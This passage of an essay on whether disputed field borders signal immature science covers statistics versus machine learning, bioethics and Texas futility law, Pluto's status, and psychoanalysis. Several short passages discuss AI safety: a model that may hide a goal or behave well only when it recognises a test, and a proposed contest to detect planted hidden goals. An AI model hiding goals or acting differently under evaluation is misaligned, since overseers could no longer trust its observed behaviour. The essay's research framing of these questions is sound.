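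Efron then divided the men by identification number instead of at random, training the forest on the low numbers and testing it on the high ones. It now misclassified 12 of 51 men. He suspects that the researchers had collected their subjects in that order and that their methods changed slightly along the way. A statistician had found a weakness in a machine learning method by using machine learning's own kind of test, and anyone can check the result without sharing his view of the aims of statistics.

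### Departments, students and credit

Much of the dispute has little to do with such results. In 2015 the University of Michigan announced a $100 million data science programme with 35 new academic posts. Michigan has a large and respected statistics department, but the programme's leaders came from engineering and medicine, and only one of more than 20 speakers at its opening symposium was from statistics. Donoho reports that many academic statisticians saw such programmes as "cultural appropriation". Michigan staff told him that statisticians had been heavily involved in planning the programme. He took this as support for his point that universities were using statistics without naming it. In 2013 the president of the American Statistical Association had written a column titled "Aren't we Data Science?"

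The argument has since extended to language models. In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?* (2025), the statistician Weijie Su argues that these models are statistical by nature because they learn from data and generate answers by random sampling. He lists alignment and evaluation among the subjects that need statisticians, which adds statistics to the disciplines with a claim on AI safety.

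The quarrel over posts, students and credit is mostly a dispute about authority. Tukey and Chambers were arguing about the scope of statistics. Green (2003) was partly doing the same in *Diversities of gifts, but the same spirit*, a presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society. Two years after Breiman's paper, Green still said that modelling underpins the subject, and he feared that statistics would break up among its fields of application.

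Only the argument between Breiman and his critics is about standards, and Kuhn thought such disputes almost non-existent during normal science. Even there, the two sides mainly disagreed about how often a statistician's purpose is prediction. They seem to accept much the same evidence once the purpose is fixed. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani see a continuum between the old and new methods where Efron sees a gulf (*Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, 2020).

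### Is statistics mature?

By some of Kuhn's signs, statistics had a paradigm when Breiman wrote. He complained that the articles in its leading theoretical journal all assumed a model for the data and then derived its mathematical consequences. We would expect such articles from people who take their foundations for granted. Peng's complaint about unchanging textbooks also suggests a paradigm, since Kuhn thought that scientists learn one from the solved problems in their textbooks.

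Statisticians also have exemplars. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed a measure of the spread of normally distributed data that he thought was more efficient than the usual one. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that the usual measure was better than any possible alternative, including Eddington's. Efron treats this as an early example of the theory of how accurate an estimate can be. He writes that statisticians did not really understand estimation until Fisher's work in the 1920s.

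The main reason for doubt is the dispute between Bayesians and frequentists over what probability means. Frequentists treat a probability as how often something would happen in the long run, so they do not assign probabilities to hypotheses. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. They start with a judgement of how likely each hypothesis is and revise it as data come in.

Frequentist and Bayesian statisticians can disagree about the same data. Suppose a researcher checks the results of a drug trial every week and stops as soon as they look convincing. A frequentist will insist on a correction, because someone who checks often enough will eventually be fooled by chance. A Bayesian who accepts the model and the starting judgement will usually regard the reason for stopping as irrelevant. People often cite statistics as a mature field, yet this dispute concerns both its standards and its foundations.

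The dispute between Bayesians and frequentists weakens the claim less than one might expect, because both camps use the same mathematics and many of the same models, and they usually reach similar conclusions when they have plenty of data. Some statisticians use both approaches. Efron analysed the prostate data with a Bayesian formula but estimated the starting probabilities from the data themselves, and flagged 29 genes for further attention. The electricians' disagreement over whether electricity was one fluid or two mattered even less, since it made no difference to any experiment, whereas a Bayesian and a frequentist may give a hospital different advice. Statistics seems to have many shared exemplars and an unfinished argument about what justifies them. This is probably enough for a paradigm in the sense of a concrete achievement, although it does not fit everything Kuhn wrote about normal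 science.

A defender of the claim could instead reply that Kuhn's conditions for maturity don't apply to statistics, because he had in mind fields that explain natural phenomena, and statisticians mostly supply methods to other people. This reply has some merit, but it would weaken the defender's own case considerably. AI safety researchers also spend much of their time developing methods, and their aim is to prevent harm, so much of AI safety may fall outside Kuhn's account for the same reason.

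### Is machine learning mature?

Machine learning researchers owe much of their agreement to shared tests. Donoho, following the linguist Mark Liberman, calls this the Common Task Framework. It has three parts: a public set of training data, competitors who all try to predict the same thing, and a referee who scores their entries on data none of them has seen. Researchers can therefore agree on who won even if they disagree about the winner's theory.

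This arrangement grew out of a failure in machine translation research. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, reviewed the American work. He thought that researchers were in awe of theories of language that did not help anyone translate, and his criticism ended most of the funding for decades. By the late 1980s a group at IBM was making progress using Canadian government documents available in both English and French. The US defence research agency DARPA then adopted common tasks for machine translation, with the standards agency NIST as referee, and later did the same for fingerprint recognition and other problems. Error rates typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off. Donoho even says that machine learning has succeeded essentially where researchers have applied this framework systematically.

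Shared tests can also change people's minds, much as Franklin's success with the Leyden jar did. Breiman went to his first neural network conference in 1992 as a sceptic because he thought the method was overhyped. He left a believer after hearing speaker after speaker report better accuracy on difficult problems than he had ever seen.

However, people can know that a method scores best without knowing why it works. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at the main machine learning conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He pointed out that alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glass-making but had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He was content with alchemy for photo-sharing, but not for health care. One of his examples was batch normalisation,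 which speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a neural network. Researchers used it widely and repeated an explanation of its success that nobody had properly tested.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers have usually built things before anyone understood them, as with the telescope and the steam engine. Researchers had already abandoned neural networks once, in the 1990s, partly because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees, and he thought this had been a serious mistake.

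Later events partly supported both Rahimi and LeCun. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the usual explanation of batch normalisation, that it keeps the distribution of signals inside the network stable. When they deliberately made the signals unstable, the network still trained about as well, so Rahimi had been right to distrust the explanation. But neural networks have improved greatly since 2017, mostly without the kind of theory he wanted, as LeCun would have predicted.

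Neither man doubted that the networks worked, so the dispute was about Kuhn's third condition for maturity, that a theory should justify a field's methods and explain their limits. Machine learning does well on Kuhn's other three conditions, but Efron observes that there is no theory of optimal prediction, so the organisers of a contest cannot know whether some untried method would do much better than the winner. He compares what is now understood about prediction algorithms to what statisticians understood about estimation before Fisher. If he is right, machine learning delivers results like a mature field but is immature in at least one respect that mattered to Kuhn, and the counterexample should not rest on machine learning alone.

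### An old border or a new field?

Another difficulty for the counterexample is that machine learning was new. Breiman dates its research community to the mid-1980s, when young computer scientists, physicists and engineers took up neural networks and decision trees. A defender of the claim could say that the border was unsettled because a new field was splitting off, as one should expect when a field is immature, and could add that the same thing happened with data science in the 2010s. Kuhn's exemption for fields that recombine mature specialties weakens this reply, since such a field can have working methods from the start. But the exemption does not show that the two old fields disagreed about a border between them.

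No single episode avoids every objection. In 1962 statistics was well established, but Tukey was mainly arguing with other statisticians, and no rival profession was claiming the work. By 2001 statistics had a rival, but it was fairly young. By 2015 both were established, but they were competing over a third field that nobody had quite defined.

Premise 2, however, is about the field whose borders are unsettled, so the age of that field's rivals is irrelevant. In 2001, statisticians had been building on Fisher's achievements for about eighty years, and they still disagreed about whether prediction without a data model was part of their subject. The strict version of the claim is therefore false, unless one denies that statistics had a paradigm, which is possible but strained.

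The dispute between statistics and machine learning does not refute the more charitable version of the claim, which is only about probability. A single case cannot show how common such disputes are among fields with a paradigm, and people chose this one because it was famous. It also does not refute the argument from disputes over standards, since what both sides could check limited those disputes in statistics.

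The history even offers some support for Kuhn's remark that a paradigm brings a more rigid definition of the field. The reformers complained that statisticians had defined their field too narrowly by the methods they already shared. Breiman warned that statisticians who defined it by familiar tools and problems would miss new opportunities. On this account, the dispute over the field's boundaries arose partly because statistics had a paradigm.

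### What joins the two sides

Statisticians and machine learning researchers share much that different groups in AI safety do not. They use the same theory of probability, can work on the same data, and often adopt each other's methods. For example, machine learning researchers developed boosting, which combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one, and for some time nobody could fully explain why it worked so well. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani connected it to logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

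A statistician's tool can just as easily be judged by a machine learning researcher's standard. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, did this with a logistic regression model he had built and described to Breiman. By textbook rules the model was poor, since only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant. But it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a more conventional model on data from one, two and three years later.

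Parts of AI safety have common ground of this sort. A security specialist and an alignment researcher can both try a prompt injection attack and see whether the model obeys it. But if an alignment researcher thinks a model is hiding a goal, and a sceptic thinks it is imitating stories about scheming machines, they have no agreed test equivalent to applying the second fertiliser alone. They may also disagree about what follows from a good result, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. AI safety researchers have shared benchmarks, but they dispute whether a better score means a safer model.

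Predictions of catastrophe are even harder to test this way, because a common task needs cases with known outcomes and there are no past AI takeovers to use. Efron's prostate example suggests that even many ordinary cases might not help much, since the random forest did far worse on men who had probably joined the study later. Safety researchers want conclusions about models more capable than any they can now test, which requires more extrapolation than going from the first half of a medical study to the second.

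Researchers might still be able to build common tasks for some of these problems. A referee could train several models, give some of them a hidden goal, and ask rival teams to find out which. The teams would not have to agree on whether the work was alignment, security or machine learning, but they would have to agree that a planted goal is enough like one that arises by itself.

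## Does bioethics versus clinical medicine refute the claim?

Bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology, is another popular counterexample. Doctors, theologians, philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1960s over who should answer these questions, yet few people conclude that doctors don't understand disease. Unlike statisticians and machine learning researchers, who could often check each other's results, a doctor and an ethicist who disagree about whether to keep a patient on a ventilator may have no result to check.

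The dispute between bioethics and clinical medicine is a weak counterexample to the strict version of the claim, because neither field is clearly a science with a paradigm. It is more useful as an example of a dispute over authority that has lasted decades without casting much doubt on what the experts know.

### How outsiders came to the bedside

Doctors once decided most ethical questions about their patients themselves. Rothman (1991), in *Strangers at the Bedside*, dates the change to a single decade. It began in 1966, when a Harvard Medical School professor exposed scandals in experiments on people, and ended in 1976 with the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose parents wanted doctors to take her off a ventilator. In between, Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years watching syphilis progress in poor black men in Tuskegee, Alabama,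 without treating them.

The government responded with rules for research. Rothman argues that these rules then spread to ordinary treatment, where they limited what a doctor could decide alone. None of this required refuting a medical theory. The Tuskegee doctors knew how to treat syphilis, which was part of the scandal.

The court in the Quinlan case directed hospitals to set up ethics committees to resolve difficult cases without a judge, according to *It’s Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey of clinical ethicists' jobs. Hospitals were slow to do so. *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016) reports that only 1 percent had a committee in 1983. In 1992 the main accrediting body for American hospitals began to require some "mechanism" for dealing with ethical conflict, and many larger hospitals now meet this requirement with a consultation service.

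### What bioethicists won and lost

The sociologist John Evans treats bioethics as a task that several professions have competed for, much as Abbott would. *A Critical History of Bioethics* (Evans, 2022) starts with meetings in the 1960s at which scientists discussed genetic engineering, organ transplants and other new techniques, and asked what humanity should aim for. Theologians thought this question was theirs and challenged the scientists' right to answer it.

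The argument changed when the government became its main audience. In 1974 Congress created a commission to identify ethical principles for research on people. Its Belmont Report named respect for persons, beneficence (doing good) and justice. Later writers expanded these to four: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Evans thinks officials liked this approach, which he calls "principlism", because they could present the principles as values all citizens shared. A short list also made their decisions look transparent. Theologians wanted to debate the aims themselves, so they lost interest in research review.

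Evans divides present-day bioethics into four territories. He considers bioethicists very secure in hospital consultation and in research review, where boards approve experiments on people. They are less secure in advising governments, and no group dominates the wider public debate. In an earlier book, *The History and Future of Bioethics*, he describes a crisis in the advisory work, with policymakers less willing to listen and observers complaining of rival Democratic and Republican bioethicists. In his account, according to a review in Commonweal, religious believers who could not make themselves heard through the profession found other ways to express their views, and activists began to compete with bioethicists for influence over policy. Evans recommends that bioethicists give up some of their work and concentrate on what they do well.

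This history gives the claim a little support, since bioethicists are most secure in the areas where they agree most about how to argue. But if Evans is right, governments and hospitals wanted a simple set of principles, and their demand helped produce both the agreement and bioethicists' secure position, even though nobody had discovered that the four principles were correct. Evans also says that doctors and scientists never objected much to the content of the principles. They disagreed with the reformers mainly over who would have discretion in applying them, which makes this an unusually clear dispute over authority.

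### Who gives the advice

Ellen Fox and two colleagues carried out the first large national survey of ethics consultation in 1999–2000 and published it in 2007. Fox (2016) recalls that bioethicists saw it as a "wake-up call", because many consultants had little training and hospitals rarely evaluated their work.

For a follow-up, *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of 600 of the country's 4,687 general hospitals. They sampled large hospitals more heavily and weighted the answers to correct for this. They telephoned each hospital to find the person most involved in ethics consultation. Between March 2017 and September 2018, 462 hospitals took part, and 372 of these also answered the detailed online survey.

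| Fox and colleagues' estimates | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with a consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Hospitals whose service handled at least one case in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Median cases per service per year | 3 | 3 |
| Cases per year, nationally | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19.1% |
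| Respondents who thought funding was sufficient | 83% | 56.5% |

The increase in consultants with advanced training was small enough that it could be due to chance. Another 41.3 percent had taught themselves, without supervision from an experienced consultant.

On average, 24 percent of a service's consultants were doctors and 23 percent were nurses. Only 2.8 percent were philosophers, and 2 percent were ethicists or bioethicists. These figures are hard to reconcile with Evans's view that bioethicists have "iron-clad jurisdiction" over hospital consultation. Perhaps bioethicists control the theory, through their principles and textbooks, while other people do most of the consulting. The averages also give a tiny rural service as much weight as a busy urban one. The survey's figures imply that hospitals with at least 400 beds, which have about one in nine of the services, handle nearly half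 of all cases, and the largest hospitals have more consultants with advanced training.

Ethics consultants disagree about what a good consultation produces. On average, services recommended a single best course of action in 46.3 percent of cases and described a range of acceptable options in 49.6 percent. *The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007) used Fox's first survey to argue that mediation should replace consultation altogether. There was also little evidence of benefit. Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation* quotes Howard Brody, who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas: "If ethics committees were a drug, they would not be approved."

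### Certifying the consultants

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities at first rejected certification for consultants. It later reversed that decision, and its certification commission began taking applications in June 2018, as Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues (2020) report in *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program*. Candidates need 400 hours of experience and must pass an exam. By August 2020, just over 300 people held the credential, according to *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020). That is roughly 1 percent of the people who carry out consultations in a year, which Fox and colleagues estimated at about 27,000.

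A writer on Baylor College of Medicine's blog objects that the requirements have little to do with the central task of helping people find the best course according to the patient's own values. The commission had justified the 400-hour minimum with a survey in which the average ethicist spent about 100 hours a year on such work. The writer replies that a minimum does not follow from an average. In *Certifying Clinical Ethics*, Klugman worried that certification would fracture bioethics. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reports that the field has no clear consensus on how to assess a consultant's competence. It also quotes a defender of the programme, who says that most other health professions started with imperfect schemes and improved them.

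Certification gives ethics consultants nothing close to doctors' legal monopoly. Bioethics Today's *One Letter Apart* notes that ethics consultants generally have no licence and that no dedicated board regulates their credentials. The society holds trademarks on its own titles, but a patient who sees different initials has no regulator to ask what they mean.

### Should ethics belong to doctors?

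Some doctors think the outsiders should never have had so large a role. Mark Siegler, a doctor at the University of Chicago, regards clinical ethics as part of medicine, not a branch of bioethics. He wants licensed clinicians to practise it in their everyday work with patients, and sees formal consultations as a small part of the field.

Singer, Pellegrino and Siegler (2001), in *Clinical ethics revisited*, take a milder position. They accept that a consultant need not be a doctor and that philosophers have much to teach. But they warn that a doctor may hand moral decisions to a consultant, that a consultant may take them over uninvited, and that nobody may feel responsible for a committee's decisions. They also see some truth in a 1997 editorial in *The Lancet*, which called ethics departments that were cut off from the medical profession "quaintly redundant".

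Fox's surveys support their case. If half of all services handle three cases a year or fewer, doctors and nurses must be dealing with nearly all ethical questions without a consultant. But the argument is also convenient for doctors, and Tuskegee is a reason not to leave ethics to them alone, since medical training did not stop the doctors there.

Bioethicists also disagree about whether their field is a discipline. Sceptics argue that it has no method of its own and borrows from philosophy, law and social science. Bioethicists could instead point to their institutes and qualifications, but this is circular, because one has to know what bioethics is before recognising a qualification in it. Defining a discipline more loosely, as an area of research and teaching, would include bioethics but do little to distinguish it from other fields.

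The scope of bioethics is also unsettled. Ray (2025), in *Bioethics’ Identity Crisis*, describes how the field has spread beyond the clinic to the social, political and commercial causes of ill health, and doubts that it did so entirely willingly. AI safety may have a similar problem, since its researchers disagree about whether their field covers all harms or mainly catastrophes.

### A family that wants treatment to continue

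Suppose a man's heart stopped three weeks ago. He has been unconscious on a ventilator since then, and his kidneys have failed. His daughter wants the hospital to keep treating him. His doctors think further treatment is futile because only about one in 200 similar patients has left hospital alive.

Doctors can say whether a ventilator is supplying a patient with enough oxygen, whether treatment is likely to cause him pain and how similar patients have fared. The last is harder to judge, because if doctors usually stop treating such patients, most will die, including some who might have recovered with more time. But the patient's daughter could accept that his chance of survival is one in 200 and still disagree with his doctors about whether to continue. She might say that her father would have wanted any chance at all, while they think that such a small chance cannot justify weeks of invasive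 treatment.

More facts about the patient's lungs would not settle whether the treatment is worth trying. Calling it "futile" obscures this question, because the word can mean either that a treatment won't work or that it might work but isn't worth it. Doctors have special knowledge about whether a treatment will work, but not about how small a chance is worth taking.

In Texas, the law says who decides. The Texas Advance Directives Act dates from 1999, and legislators changed it considerably in 2023. The current steps are in the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023), which applies only to patients who cannot decide or communicate:

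1. An "ethics or medical committee" reviews the doctor's refusal to continue. The doctor cannot serve on the committee during the review, and the hospital must keep the patient on life support meanwhile.
2. The hospital gives the daughter at least seven days' written notice of the meeting, unless both sides agree to less. She can attend with close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer, and can argue for treatment. The committee then deliberates without her or the doctors treating her father.
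3. The committee considers whether treatment would prolong the natural process of dying or hasten death, cause severe pain that its benefits don't outweigh, or seriously worsen other life-threatening problems. It also considers the prevailing standard of care and any wishes the patient clearly documented.
4. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must try to transfer the patient to someone willing to treat him. His doctors may first have to perform a tracheostomy or insert a feeding tube, if this would make another hospital more likely to accept him.
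5. After a further 25 days, the doctors may stop life support. They must continue pain relief and, with some exceptions, artificial food and water.

The daughter can ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only if the extra time would probably lead to a willing doctor or hospital. The judge does not decide whether the treatment is appropriate, so the committee's view on that question is effectively final within the hospital. The procedure does not require any committee member to have trained in ethics.

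Families had less time before the 2023 changes. The minimum notice used to be 48 hours, according to the Texas Hospital Association, and the older wording in LegalFix's *Procedure if Not Effectuating a Directive or Treatment Decision* allowed doctors to stop treatment after ten days. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) also barred committees from considering an existing disability unless it is relevant to whether treatment is medically appropriate.

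The law forbids the committee to judge the patient's quality of life. But the members may have to decide whether the benefit of treatment outweighs the pain, and they probably can't do this without some view of what his remaining life is worth to him. The legislators therefore declared that a decision on any of the listed grounds does not count as a judgement about quality of life. In effect, they gave the committee a moral question described largely in medical terms.

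Nobody knows how often hospitals use the procedure. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that the state received no reports between September and December 2023. This means little, because hospitals have 180 days to file and the new rules had been in force for only four months. Later reports also show almost no use, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), which offers four possible explanations: the two sides usually reach an agreement, families give in because they expect to lose, doctors give in to avoid trouble, or hospitals don't report their cases. If families give in, the dispute over authority may be less settled than it appears from the figures.

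### Neither field is a good counterexample

Clinical medicine doesn't refute the strict version of the claim, because Kuhn set medicine apart as a field that exists to meet a social need. Doctors do rely on physiology and microbiology, which have paradigms, but bioethicists dispute who should make decisions about patients. They don't claim any of the work of microbiologists, so the dispute isn't over the borders of a mature science.

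Bioethics doesn't refute the claim either, because although its borders are unsettled, it probably has no paradigm. The best candidate is principlism, which consultants learn from textbooks (Evans mentions one that prints the four principles on a pocket card). But principlism doesn't give them the shared standard for judging solutions that an exemplar would. Two consultants could apply the same principles to the man on the ventilator and disagree, one stressing his autonomy and the other the harm of further treatment, and the principles don't determine which should prevail.

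This is roughly what we would expect if the claim were true. But it isn't strong evidence for the claim, because bioethicists don't try to explain nature, and one who solved no Kuhnian puzzles would not have failed as a bioethicist. Like contract law, bioethics may not be the kind of field that can be an immature science.

The case does undermine the step from a dispute over authority to doubts about knowledge, because doctors could lose all authority over the decision and still know as much medicine as before. The daughter can challenge the doctors' right to decide while relying on their estimate of her father's chances. Since the 1960s, courts, legislators and ethicists have all taken some of the decision away from doctors without disputing how a ventilator works.

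A dispute over authority can also affect which medical facts are established. Texas Right to Life's *Houston Hospital Declares Father Brain Dead After Family Refuses Apnea Test* describes a case from February 2026, but the organisation campaigns against the Texas law and this is only one side's account. It says that a family refused a test for brain death and that the hospital then began the 25-day process. Two days before the committee was due to meet, the hospital carried out other tests without telling the family and declared the man dead. If this account is accurate, the family and the hospital disagreed about who could authorise a medical test as well as about the value of treatment.

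### How far the comparison extends to AI

Some disputes about AI have the same structure as the one over the ventilator. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives dangerous help in one of every 200 attempts. They can perhaps lower that rate, but they cannot determine from the rate alone whether the model's benefits justify releasing it. "Safe", like "futile", combines an estimate of what will happen with a value judgement, in this case about which risks are acceptable. A dispute among ethicists, officials and company executives over who should make that judgement is not evidence that the evaluators measured badly.

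AI ethicists also resemble the outsiders who entered medicine, because they often argue that the people a system affects should have a say in it. If a safety researcher replied that only people who understand the models should decide, they would be making much the same mistake as a doctor who treats "futile" as a purely medical term.

But the comparison depends on both sides accepting the same facts, and in AI safety they often don't. The doctors based their estimate on patients they had already treated. Evaluators who measure one failure in 200 tests may not know whether that rate will hold once people use the model, and researchers disagree much more about the chance of a catastrophe. A dispute over who should assess that chance is partly a dispute over whose methods work, so it does bear on the state of the science.

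Many AI ethicists study how systems fail, as well as questions of value, and they often explain failures differently from safety researchers. Leaving the facts to safety researchers and the values to ethicists would therefore decide a good part of their disagreement in the safety researchers' favour.

The Texas law shows another difference. It requires committees to consider the "prevailing standard of care", which they can do because doctors have standards to consult. Legislators writing a similar clause for AI would have to choose among the standards of alignment researchers, security specialists and safety engineers, and for some risks they might find no standard.

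The law also eases the pressure by letting a family look for another hospital. A second hospital that continues treatment mostly affects one patient and the people around him. But if one AI company holds back a model that seems too dangerous and another releases a similar one, the release exposes everyone to the risk, including people who agreed with the first company. Governments may therefore have to settle who decides about such models before researchers agree on what the models will do.

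## Across many fields, do settled borders go with scientific consensus?

Statistics and bioethics are only two cases. They can show that settled borders and scientific consensus don't always go together, but not how often they do. Unsettled borders make it more likely that a field lacks a paradigm only if border disputes are more common in fields whose members disagree on the foundations than in fields whose members agree.

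Nobody seems to have tested whether fields with settled borders have more scientific consensus. Several researchers have measured agreement in different fields, but they did not measure how settled the fields' borders were.

### Four combinations

A field's borders can be settled or disputed, and its members can agree or disagree about its foundations. All four combinations occur:

| | High agreement on foundations | Low agreement on foundations |
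|---|---|---|
| **Disputed borders** | Planetary science (over what a planet is); biochemistry and molecular biology; statistics | Sociology; early psychology; bioethics; electricity before Franklin |
| **Settled borders** | Organic chemistry | Psychoanalysis in the mid-twentieth century |

One example is enough to fill a cell, so the table shows which combinations are possible but not how common they are. Settled borders are also harder to document than disputed ones because people rarely write about the absence of a dispute, so a list of well-known cases will contain too many disputes.

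Organic chemistry is the study of carbon compounds. By convention, organic chemists leave a few simple ones, such as carbon dioxide, to inorganic chemists, and hardly anyone objects. Since the nineteenth century they have agreed that a compound's properties depend on how its atoms are joined, and students everywhere learn many of the same reactions. Organic chemists still argue, and they disagreed for decades about the structure of a single ion, the 2-norbornyl cation, but that dispute did not put the borders of their field in doubt.

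Biochemists and molecular biologists had more trouble with their border. In 1963 the biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained that molecular biologists were practising biochemistry without a licence. He had supplied some of their best evidence by finding that DNA contains equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. James Watson and Francis Crick explained this by pairing the bases in their double helix. The two groups could compete for posts and credit while agreeing about what DNA was. Many universities now put both groups in one department.

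Sociology is the usual example of a field with disputed borders and little agreement. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) quotes the sociologist Nicos Mouzelis, who complained of "a total lack of communication between warring schools". Early psychology was similar. In 1892 William James called it only the hope of a science, and at Harvard, where he taught, psychologists shared a department with philosophers until the 1930s.

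### What is a planet?

Pluto was the ninth planet from 1930 until 2006. In the 1990s astronomers began to find other bodies beyond Neptune with orbits like Pluto's, and in 2005 they found Eris, which is about a third more massive than Pluto (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*). This made it hard to justify calling Pluto a planet but not Eris.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which is responsible for naming celestial bodies, voted in August 2006 on how to define a planet. Some proposals would have raised the number of planets to as many as 14 (Cooper, 2026, *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*). The members instead decided that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it round, and have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many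 other icy bodies, so it failed the last condition and became a "dwarf planet".

Many scientists never accepted the IAU's definition of a planet. In *IAU Planet Definition*, Sarma, Baruah and Sarma (2008) described a group who had "raised the banner of revolt", and proposed an amended definition. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) goes much further. It argues that the IAU should withdraw its definition and that planetary scientists have always used the word "planet" for geologically complex bodies, whatever they orbit, which would make our Moon a planet.

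The two sides want to use the word "planet" for different purposes. A researcher who studies how orbits change over time has good reason to distinguish bodies that dominate their region from those that don't. A researcher who studies mountains and glaciers can find both on Pluto, regardless of what orbits near it. The dispute is mainly about scope, but also about authority, because the critics object to astronomers fixing a term that planetary scientists use every day.

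The two sides in the debate over whether Pluto is a planet do not doubt each other's measurements. The International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote to classify Pluto as a dwarf planet did not require a change of course for the New Horizons spacecraft, which had launched seven months earlier and reached Pluto in 2015. Paul Byrne, a planetary scientist who would count Pluto and all the other dwarf planets as planets, accepts that the debate is partly semantic.

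New discoveries continue to cause the same problem. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a red star orbited by a brown dwarf, an object heavier than a planet but too light to be a star. A ball of gas almost as large as Jupiter orbits the brown dwarf every 171 days. Astronomers had worked out its orbit but did not know whether to call it a planet, a moon or something else.

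The planet dispute is about what counts as a planet, not about the borders of a field. Nobody claims that people who study Pluto have left planetary science. Biochemistry is therefore the better example of rival disciplines. The planet dispute is closer to the arguments over whether "safe" covers biased outputs, which are also about what a central term should include. It shows that scientists can disagree about such a term for twenty years, even after a formal vote, and still understand their subject.

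### A closed profession without an agreed theory

Psychoanalysts had the opposite combination. Sigmund Freud and his followers founded an international association in 1910, and within a few years Alfred Adler and Carl Jung had both left over theoretical disagreements with Freud. In 1912 several of Freud's closest colleagues formed a secret committee to defend his central ideas.

In the 1920s the association adopted the Berlin institute's training system. A candidate had to undergo analysis with an approved analyst, attend seminars and treat patients under supervision. The institute decided who could enter, who could train others and who had qualified. At many institutes the candidate's own analyst also reported on whether the candidate was ready, which probably discouraged open dissent. In the United States, the main association generally trained only doctors from 1938.

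It was therefore usually clear who was a psychoanalyst in the association's sense, but much less clear what psychoanalysts believed. During the Second World War, members of the British society held a long series of meetings about Melanie Klein's theories. Klein thought infants have complex fantasies and inner conflicts in their first months, while Anna Freud and her supporters thought much of this developed years later. The two sides also disagreed about how to analyse children, and each cited clinical material that the other interpreted differently.

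The meetings did not settle the question. In 1946 the society agreed to run two parallel training courses, one of them for Anna Freud's followers. Both led to the same membership, so the members stayed in one profession without agreeing on one theory. In his 1987 address "One Psychoanalysis or Many?", Robert Wallerstein, the president of the international association, accepted that analysts held many theories, though he thought they had much in common when they worked with patients.

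The association could still be strict about its borders. In 1963 it would recognize a French society only if the society removed Jacques Lacan from its list of training analysts, largely because he would not keep to the standard session length. He founded his own school the next year.

These borders were less settled among outsiders. American psychologists resented their exclusion, and in 1985 four of them sued under antitrust law. The settlement opened the institutes to more non-doctors. But for several decades, anyone who judged fields by how clearly they defined their membership would have rated psychoanalysis well above sociology and probably above statistics. That clarity came from control over training and was little evidence of whether Klein was right about infants.

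### Asking the researchers

Measurements of many fields might show how often settled borders and consensus go together, even if individual cases can't. In 1972 Janice Lodahl and Gerald Gordon published an influential attempt to measure consensus. According to Pfeffer's *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* (1993), they surveyed professors and chairs in 20 departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. The respondents ranked seven fields (those four plus biology, economics and psychology) by how much consensus each had on laws, theory and methods.

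The respondents largely agreed on the ranking, with physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. Social scientists also reported less agreement about what to teach and what to require for a graduate degree.

A survey like this measures reputation, and respondents may have repeated what everyone says about physics. Other researchers looked for signs that don't depend on opinion. They reasoned that people who agree need fewer words to explain themselves, and that departments can build long chains of prerequisites only if teachers agree on what comes first. Pfeffer reports that a scale based on the length of dissertations and of these chains correlated at more than 0.8 with the survey's ranking. This makes it less likely that the ranking is only prejudice, although seven fields is a small sample.

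None of these questions was about borders, but Pfeffer suggests a connection. He thinks fields with more consensus compete better for money and can act together more easily. He feared that his own field, the study of organisations, would lose out to the more united economists because its members valued having many theories and methods. If he is right, settled borders and consensus might go together partly because united groups win their territorial disputes.

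### Agreement at the frontier

The sociologist Stephen Cole doubted that the natural sciences had much more consensus than the social sciences. *The Hierarchy of the sciences* (1983) brought together seven years of his studies. He distinguished a field's core, the knowledge in its textbooks, from its research frontier, where people are still deciding what to believe. Physics had a larger and firmer core than sociology, but at the frontier he found "no systematic differences between sciences at the top and at the bottom" (quoted in Biancani, *A Hard Science is Good to Find*).

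Part of his evidence came from an experiment on 150 grant proposals that scientists had sent to the US National Science Foundation, 50 each in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. The foundation had funded half of them. Cole and two colleagues had new reviewers rate every proposal, then compared their average ratings with those of the original reviewers. The correlation was 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.62 in solid-state physics and 0.66 in economics, so the economists agreed with one another at least as much as the physicists did.

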